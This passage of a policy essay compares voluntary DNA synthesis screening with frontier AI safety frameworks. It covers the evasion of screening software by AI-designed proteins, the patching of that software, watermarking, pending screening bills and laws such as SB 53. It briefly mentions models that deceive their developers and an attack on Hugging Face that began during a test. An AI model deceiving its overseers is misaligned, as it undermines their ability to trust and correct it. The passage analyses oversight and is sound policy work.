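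Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, even if chatbots had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13 percent, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference. The models tested are also more than a year old. The result is evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one then or a larger one now.

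Chatbots helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Its headline figure of 4.16 times seems to be an odds ratio, which makes the gain sound somewhat larger. Chatbots made no clear difference on one of the tests, which asked for long answers about virology.

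Together, the two studies suggest that hands-on skill was a bigger obstacle than information. That is some reassurance about design tools too, because a person with a design still has to make it work in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that AI-run laboratory robots could lower this barrier.

### Screening software before and after repair

Design tools can produce proteins that resemble nothing in the databases that screening software relies on. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) used open-source design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern and ran them through the screening software that DNA companies use. The software could not reliably detect the altered versions.

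The team kept the finding quiet while it worked with screening companies and DNA makers on a patch. This took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, and DNA companies around the world received the patch. Detection improved greatly for the designs most likely to work. The experiment was done entirely on computers, so it did not show that any of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

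*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test of four repaired tools, using 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless controls. Two tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both did better.

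They scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of error:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool labels correctly, *FP* is the number of false alarms, and *FN* is the number of dangerous sequences it misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. On one of the harder settings, the four tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that got 90 percent of each right would score 0.8, and one that got 75 percent right would score 0.5. So a DNA company's protection depends considerably on which software it buys.

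The 2026 test has two weaknesses as evidence of safety. Its dangerous designs were all ones that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study, so it measured whether detection held up under harder conditions, not whether the tools would catch something new. Several of the scientists also worked for companies that make screening software or DNA. They nonetheless acknowledged that existing screening software will become ineffective if design tools learn to make working proteins with very little similarity to natural ones. Current design tools seem largely unable to do this, and a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins supports this. Software that screens sequences by predicted function instead of similarity is not ready for use.

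### A protein model from a university

The rules that apply to a design tool depend heavily on who made it and how large it is. ProteinMPNN, which anyone can download, has fewer than two million parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A university group that trained a protein model for a week on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 40 percent of their top speed, would use about 2 × 10^21 calculations, a fiftieth of the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

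The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover this model either. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a model is generally one that was trained with more than 10^23 calculations and can generate language or turn text into images or video, whereas a protein model generates only proteins. The act also exempts models built solely for scientific research.

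The remaining rules are biosecurity rules, and they apply only when somebody orders DNA. In the United States, the November 2026 policy covers orders from federally funded researchers, and companies follow their own practices for other orders. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of risky synthetic DNA, and of the machines that print it, to check their customers. Like the American policy, the proposal covers the physical product, so the university could still publish its model without asking anyone.

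Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, which suggests developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

### A genome model with pathogen data left out

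Evo 2 is a much larger model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with university researchers and Nvidia. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each letter:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24

Evo 2's training used about 20 times the computation set as the biological threshold in the 2023 order, but the order had ended the month before the model's release. Even in force, the order addressed companies and required them to report on their models, without telling them which data to leave out. The European definition doesn't cover Evo 2 because the model doesn't generate language, although its training exceeded 10^23 calculations.

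The developers voluntarily excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from the training data as a safeguard. This may make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The safeguard also can't be permanent, because the weights are public and Arc can't stop someone from retraining a copy. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

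*ADAPT*, a 2026 article on AI-enabled biological threats, reports that scientists published the first working AI-written genomes in September 2025. Five months earlier, the US National Academies had written that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. The genomes were for viruses that infect only bacteria, and they were similar enough to natural ones for ordinary screening to detect. Researchers hope to use such viruses against bacterial infections.

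### A frontier chatbot

A frontier chatbot is subject to more AI rules than the other two. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. The developer's own safety framework usually covers biological weapons too. In the United States, no federal law imposes similar duties.

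These rules cover what the chatbot says. The chatbot may refuse a dangerous request, but its developer can't see what the user then does with an open design tool or orders from a DNA company. Chan and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse harmful requests transfers poorly to protein and genome models, because they process sequences and have no representation of the user's intent.

| Model | AI rules | Biosecurity rules | Main gap |
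|---|---|---|---|
| University protein model, open weights | None that bind | Screening, if someone orders DNA | No check before release |
| Genome model without pathogen data | The 2023 US order's threshold, now revoked | Screening, if someone orders DNA | Others can add the data back |
| Frontier chatbot | EU duties for systemic risk, the company's own framework | Screening, if someone orders DNA | Use of other tools after the conversation |

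DNA screening is the only safeguard that all three share, and each gap makes it more important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses 80 percent of people who want help with a dangerous design, and that screening catches 90 percent of the orders from the rest. Then 2 in 100 people get the DNA. If they all use an open tool that refuses no one, 10 in 100 do. If that tool's designs are also harder to recognise and screening catches only 60 percent of the orders, 40 in 100 do.

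### What designers have promised

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins, including David Baker of the University of Washington and the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, published voluntary commitments. They pledged to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen, and help improve screening.

Like the Asilomar scientists, the signatories were regulating their own field, but they did not pause anything or promise to keep risky models private. The promise about DNA may matter most, because protein designers are the DNA companies' customers. In Maurer's theory, private standards last when large buyers insist on them, as AstraZeneca did. But a university laboratory buys much less than a drug company, and nobody checks whether the signatories keep their promises, so their pressure on the DNA companies is probably weak.

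Two months earlier, Baker had gone further by proposing, with the geneticist George Church, to collect and store the DNA sequences of artificial proteins for use in screening, according to Hunter (2024) in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*. The DNA companies' consortium, the IGSC, has also revised its protocol twice, partly in response to AI, according to *ADAPT*.

A newer idea is to mark designed proteins so that DNA companies can recognise them. Academic researchers proposed this for protein models in *FoldMark* (2024). In September 2026 Google DeepMind published SynthID Bio, a version that works with ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3. ProteinMPNN can usually place any of several amino acids at each position. SynthID Bio uses a secret key to bias the selection slightly, and someone with the key can later calculate how likely a sequence is to carry the mark.

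The watermark must not stop the protein from working. DeepMind designed proteins to attach to three targets and found that marked and unmarked versions worked equally well in the laboratory, according to Help Net Security's *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026). Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* reports that the method detects more than 99 percent of marked proteins and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unmarked ones.

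A watermark could save DNA companies much of the work of reviewing unfamiliar sequences. Suppose a company receives 10,000 of them, 6,000 from trusted design tools that add the mark. With a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it could identify about 5,940 of the marked sequences and would wrongly accept about 4 of the other 4,000, leaving roughly 4,000 for closer review instead of 10,000.

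A watermark offers little protection against someone who wants to cause harm, because they can use a tool that doesn't add one. Experts told Live Science that AI can also remove the mark, and DeepMind lists deliberate tampering as an unsolved problem. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* says a watermark can't prevent misuse by itself but can signal that a sequence came from a tool with other safeguards. Companies could use that signal to speed up trusted orders, but this would give people a reason to forge the mark, so companies would still need to screen the orders that carry it.

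The repair of the screening software is stronger evidence for self-regulation than the promises or the watermark. AI researchers found a flaw in another industry's safeguard, competing companies worked together to fix it, and tests before and after show that detection improved. No law required this work, but the law did not require screening either, so the repair helps only where a company chooses to screen.

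### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, asked Congress to change that. They were among the signatories of the Foundation for American Innovation's *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, who urged Congress to act that session to require DNA companies to screen orders and keep records. The signatories also said that states should consider requirements based on existing guidelines in the meantime.

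Their reason was that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. The novice trial is a reason not to read too much into such scores, but mandatory screening would make sense even if chatbots had so far helped very little.

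The AI executives were asking for a binding rule on another industry. Screening laws would cost their companies almost nothing and would not limit what models they could train or release. Baker and the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed the letter, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Their signatures weaken the uncharitable reading that the executives wanted DNA companies to deal with risks created by AI. As Ansa's chief executive has argued, companies that already screen gain from a law that binds their competitors. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a screening bill in February.

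The letter therefore counts against using the DNA companies' record as a precedent for voluntary rules alone. After 17 years of the IGSC's protocol, two companies with experience of voluntary screening asked the government to make screening compulsory.

### Govern the model

Some proposals would put the main duty on developers. Yassif, Teran and Palmer want safeguards built into protein design models themselves (*AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*). Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important safeguard because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others. They would match access to risk, from releasing most tools openly to limiting a few to vetted users.

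This need not mean restricting biology in general. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* starts from the premise that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, and focuses on the limited areas that involve pathogens capable of great harm. A rule could likewise require tests for a tool that predicts how a virus might become more infectious, but not for one that designs enzymes.

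Many of the relevant models are hard to regulate because they are small, cheap to train and already public. Microsoft's team needed only open-source software to find the flaw in screening. A government can't recall those tools, and a compute threshold low enough to cover the next ones would also cover ordinary university projects. Rules on new models would also put the greatest burden on careful developers, who are most likely to submit to a test. This objection is weaker for the largest genome models, which few organisations can train, and it doesn't apply to dangerous abilities that no public model has yet.

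### Govern the synthesis step

Sandbrink and the signatories of the June letter put more emphasis on screening DNA synthesis. A screening law would apply whether a design came from a chatbot, an open tool or a textbook, and it would leave researchers free to share models. The evidence so far supports this position fairly well, since repaired screening software still catches most of what current design tools can produce.

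Some of the strongest doubts come from people who build screening systems. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* says that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's hands for many years, but that progress in protein design will gradually undermine it. As companies become able to learn less from the sequence, they have to learn more from the customer. Edward You, who represented the FBI when officials wrote the 2010 screening guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that they did much less work on customers' intentions than on sequences. Better customer checks would help, but *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that they can't replace sequence checks, and a customer with good credentials may still order something dangerous by mistake. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that benchtop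 machines can also let users bypass the supplier.

### Divide the duties

Chan and colleagues favour dividing the safeguards among the organisations involved. Model developers would test for dangerous abilities and limit access where necessary. Cloud companies would watch for misuse. DNA companies would check customers and screen orders for dangerous functions as well as known dangerous sequences, and makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers would build screening into their machines. Laboratories would require a person's approval before an AI system ran a risky experiment. Funders would attach conditions to grants, and regulators would set minimum standards and verify that everyone met them.

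This fits the evidence best, since each safeguard has a known weakness and few share the same one. It also fits how the 2025 flaw came to light. DNA companies knew how to screen, but people who understood design tools had to show them what they were missing.

However, with so many parties involved, each can treat the others' safeguards as a reason to relax its own. A university may publish a risky model because DNA companies screen orders, while a DNA company may put off new software because AI developers test their models. When something goes wrong, it may be unclear who failed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no binding system exists to verify synthesis screening or access to models, so for now each party has to trust what the others say.

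Someone also has to examine the chain as a whole. In 2025 a team at Microsoft did this, looking for the flaw because the company's chief scientific officer thought the question was worth asking. Nobody had assigned Microsoft that job, and no one is obliged to do it when the next generation of design tools comes out.

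## When voluntary rules become law

Twist and Ansa, the two DNA makers that signed the June 2026 letter, already screened orders voluntarily and wanted Congress to make screening compulsory. Their request suggests that biology's self-regulation could also be read as a stage before law. Companies work out which checks are practical, and a legislature later imposes them on everyone. On that reading, the frontier labs' promises would only have to hold until laws replaced them.

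A federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening of gene synthesis orders in December 2006. Twenty years later, no US law requires every DNA synthesis company to screen orders.

### The government's version of the private standards

In 2007 a government working group took up the board's recommendation and chose voluntary guidance, partly because officials could revise guidance more easily than a law as the science changed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the final version on 12 October 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* reports that many in the industry were relieved to have a standard, but that some thought companies already held themselves to a higher one.

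The complaint was largely right about sequences. HHS kept the draft's rule that companies had to investigate an order only if its closest known match was on an official list of dangerous agents. Some commenters wanted companies to investigate any sequence similar enough to a dangerous organism's, even if a harmless organism was a closer match. HHS refused because this would have taken much more expert time, and nobody had a good way to decide how similar a sequence had to be. Both private standards relied more on human judgement. But HHS's rule was fairly close to the IGSC's protocol, because the IGSC also investigated only sequences from regulated agents, and HHS left companies free to investigate others.

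HHS asked for more customer screening than the IGSC did. It described warning signs in an order, told companies to check who would use the DNA when that was not the buyer, and suggested asking for references from customers not affiliated with an institution. The guidance was weaker than both private standards on the part that cost companies the most, but not in every respect.

The IGSC said in January 2010 that the draft guidance largely matched its own protocol. The 2017 revision of the protocol was partly meant to help members follow the guidance, but it also went further by including a shared database of regulated pathogens that the consortium had to update every year. Maurer's judgement that work on stronger private standards essentially stopped after the government's draft is therefore right for some years, but the work later resumed.

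HHS had promised to review its guidance regularly. The White House began a review in 2018 but let it lapse, and HHS restarted the work in August 2020. In July 2023, Senator John Hickenlooper's office complained in *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023) that the guidance had not changed since 2010. HHS finished the revision later that year, 13 years after the original, although officials had chosen guidance because it was easy to change.

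### What the Senate bill would require

Members of Congress introduced several bills on gene synthesis in July 2023. One would have required HHS to write screening rules for DNA companies. It went to a House subcommittee three days after its introduction, and CongressDocket (2023), a bill tracker, lists no later action.

On 29 January 2026 Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the bill that has the most support now, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Cotton is a Republican and Klobuchar a Democrat, and according to Hopkins theirs was the first bill from both parties to require screening in the private sector. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to customers in the United States, and anyone who sells them machines for making it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules that require these companies to:

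- screen orders against an official list of dangerous sequences, which the department could extend quickly when scientists identified a new danger;
- verify that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose;
- share information, in a form that protects customers' privacy, so that someone can notice an order split among several companies.

The first two duties come almost directly from the IGSC's protocol. Companies have found the third hard to do alone, since each sees only its own orders.

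The bill's main addition is enforcement. Auditors would check whether companies had screened orders and customers properly, and testers would send fake dangerous orders at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem, and could then lose its certified status. The Attorney General could also sue. A court could order the company to stop breaking the rules, or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organisation. Both limits would rise with inflation.

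Those sums may be too small to deter a large company. Suppose a company fills 200,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 percent of them, and each review costs $100. Skipping the reviews would save $200,000 a year, so the company would save money on average if its yearly chance of paying one maximum award was below about 27 percent. At a million orders a year, it would save more than the maximum award. A court order to stop, or the loss of every federally funded customer, would probably deter a large company more than the damages.

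Under the senators' proposal, universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could skip customer checks. The department would have to update its rules at least every two years. The White House policy of November 2026, which binds only federally funded researchers, calls for a review at least every four years, according to NTI. A binding rule with a deadline for revision could therefore keep up with the technology better than the voluntary guidance did.

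### Where the measures stood in December 2026

The Cotton-Klobuchar bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day it was introduced, according to the official print of U.S. Senate's *S. 3741* (2026). A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had passed by mid-November. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI was already asking for a single combined bill early in the next Congress.

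The House did pass a much narrower bill, H.R. 3029, in July. It directs NIST to research screening and bring companies together to write voluntary standards. In *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee lists the absence of "new federal mandates" among the bill's merits.

California acted earlier on a smaller scale. Hopkins's table of American policies lists only one statute already in effect, a 2022 California law on gene synthesis and the state's public universities. Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced a broader bill, AB 1864, in February 2026.

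| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, US Senate | Requires screening, with audits and damages | In committee |
| H.R. 10197, US House | Covers the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | In committee |
| H.R. 3029, US House | Develops voluntary standards | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| AB 1864, California | Requires companies in the state to screen orders and customers | Still a bill in mid-2026 |
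| UK guidance | Asks companies and customers to follow screening practices | Published in October 2024, voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Requires screening, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| Gene Technology Bill, New Zealand | Requires screening | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

New Zealand's bill shows one drawback of waiting for a law. Hardly anyone seems to object to its screening duty, but the bill is about genetically modified organisms, which people have argued over for decades. A company can adopt a screening protocol without waiting for that argument to be settled.

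### Why companies ask for a mandate

Ansa's chief executive, Jason Gammack, fears losing orders to competitors that don't screen. A law requiring screening would remove that fear at little expense to companies like his, which already pay for most of the work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American firms already apply the standards in the Senate bill. The industry's support is therefore sincere, but it would be stronger evidence that companies are willing to accept regulation if they had endorsed duties that none of them yet performed, such as passing surprise tests with fake orders.

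The companies also want to know which rules they will face. Gammack warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around, and he wants one federal standard. The Senate bill would replace voluntary federal guidance on screening, but it might not create a single standard, because it has no clause that overrides state law and California could still add its own requirements.

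A screening law could also help larger companies by putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Hopkins sees the same risk of regulatory capture here that Sacks saw in AI. If complying cost every company $200,000 a year, it would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million, and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earned $2 million. The Senate bill would offer technical help but has no exemption for small companies. An exemption would defeat the law's purpose, since someone who wanted dangerous DNA would order it from an exempt company. Free screening software and public standards are better remedies because they lower the cost of complying without exempting anyone.

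Domestic screening would also do little about orders placed abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of more than 700 known providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, as IFP recommends. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* is probably right that a purely American system would leave customers free to order from countries with looser rules.

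Hopkins expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad. Hopkins estimates that the United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and that its rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That depends on foreign companies applying the same checks to all their customers. The Senate bill covers only companies that sell to people in the United States, so it would exclude foreign companies with no customers there, and apparently American companies with none there either. NTI wants a combined bill to cover sales to foreign customers too.

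Some supporters of screening now doubt that a law on DNA orders will be enough. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the November policy a big step, but warn that new techniques and AI agents have made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, and that they may one day have to give it lower priority. They work for Sentinel Bio, which has funded screening for years, so this admission goes against their interest. Congress could pass the law that the industry asked for just as screening becomes less effective.

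### The same path in AI

Frontier labs got their first binding safety law in America much sooner. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. On 29 September 2025, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It took effect in January 2026.

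SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with the most requirements for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

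The legislature took SB 53's central idea from the labs, which had published frameworks since 2023, but it left the content of those frameworks mostly to the companies. The state can penalize a lab for breaking its own rules, but the lab can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

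The law's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so it may not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and developers have had to register since November 2026. Its sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, had also introduced a bill on DNA screening, which Hopkins lists.

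A law on AI doesn't always need a period of self-regulation first. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars companies from offering AI as a therapist, and since January 2026 another has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Legislators didn't need the labs' safety frameworks for either law, because they could extend existing rules on professional licences and civil rights.

The European Union began drafting its AI Act in 2021, before any frontier lab had published a safety framework. It then drew on the labs' practice for the details. Under a code of practice from July 2025, the largest developers write a safety framework, set risk levels in advance and test models against them. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since 2 August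 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta still has to obey the act, and this power to bind companies that don't agree is the main thing a law has that a voluntary agreement lacks.

The US government has gone in the other direction. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Like Gammack, OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to meet the same standard. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a national law might also spare OpenAI from complying with several states' laws.

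On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", but Clayton still can't fine a company for ignoring a voluntary agreement.

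### What each law had to copy

| | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| First private rules | Shared standards, November 2009 | Separate company frameworks, from September 2023 |
| First binding US safety law on private companies | None nationally; the Senate bill came after 16 years | California's SB 53, after two years |
| What private practice supplied | A procedure for checking each order and customer | A habit of publishing thresholds and plans |
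| Who would set the standard | The Commerce Department | Mostly the company, under California's law |
| Who would test compliance | Auditors and testers with fake orders | Mostly the company, under California's law |

AI moved from voluntary rules to law more quickly, which produced a weaker kind of law. DNA companies had spent years screening orders in roughly the same way, so senators could write a bill that required screening and called for tests of whether companies did it properly. A tester can order a dangerous sequence and see whether the company catches it. AI labs had no equivalent accepted procedure, so California required them to disclose their own safety plans. That was probably a sensible first law, but it made only part of self-regulation binding.

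The triggers for action also differed. Hopkins credits the recent activity on DNA to the pandemic, concern about foreign weapons programmes and the prospect that AI would help people build biological weapons. Cotton's reasons included keeping American biotechnology out of the hands of "bad actors" and away from outdated federal policies, as quoted in Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). No attack with synthetic DNA prompted this activity. California also legislated on AI before the incidents of 2026, mainly out of concern about future models. The incidents led OpenAI to ask for a law, but their immediate result in Washington was the accord.

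### Do voluntary rules delay legislation?

Self-regulation may be more a substitute for law than a step towards it if it makes a law look unnecessary. The history of DNA screening gives this suspicion some support. When the government issued its guidance in 2010, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall praised it as cheap and adaptable and argued against stricter oversight. Five years later, a study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies complied widely, which left legislators with less reason to act. The study also found that companies would have a strong incentive to comply if federally funded scientists could buy only from those that screened, but the government did not announce such a rule until 2024.

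The success of H.R. 3029 supports the same conclusion. The House passed this bill for voluntary standards and left the binding one in committee. Members who want to show concern about biosecurity can now cite their vote for a bill that imposes no requirements. But H.R. 3029 could also help a later mandate, because auditors would need a reliable way to measure whether screening works.

Voluntary rules can't explain the whole delay, however. Hopkins counts three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years after 2022. Most were reports, letters and bills, so the count measures interest in the subject rather than progress towards a law. The IGSC's protocol existed through most of the first period and all of the second, so something else must have made legislators more interested. The pandemic and AI are the obvious candidates. Congress also passes few laws of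 any kind, even when both parties agree.

Congress regulated live pathogens in response to incidents. In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by mail, and the next year Congress told the government to regulate such transfers. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress took less than a year to require laboratories that held dangerous pathogens to register. DNA companies have had no comparable incident. This pattern suggests that legislators were waiting for one, and would probably have been slow to regulate DNA orders even without a private protocol. The comparison is imperfect, because the protocol may have helped prevent an incident.

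In AI, voluntary rules did not prevent laws in California, New York or Europe, and the labs' frameworks made those laws easier to write. The White House accord could still make a federal law less likely. OpenAI had asked for binding rules 20 days earlier, after a serious incident, and the government responded with promises that nobody can enforce. This doesn't prove that the accord displaced a law, since Trump had already rejected new guardrails by mid-September and Congress might have done nothing anyway. But opponents of a law can cite the accord, as they could cite the 2010 guidance during the 13 years it went unrevised.
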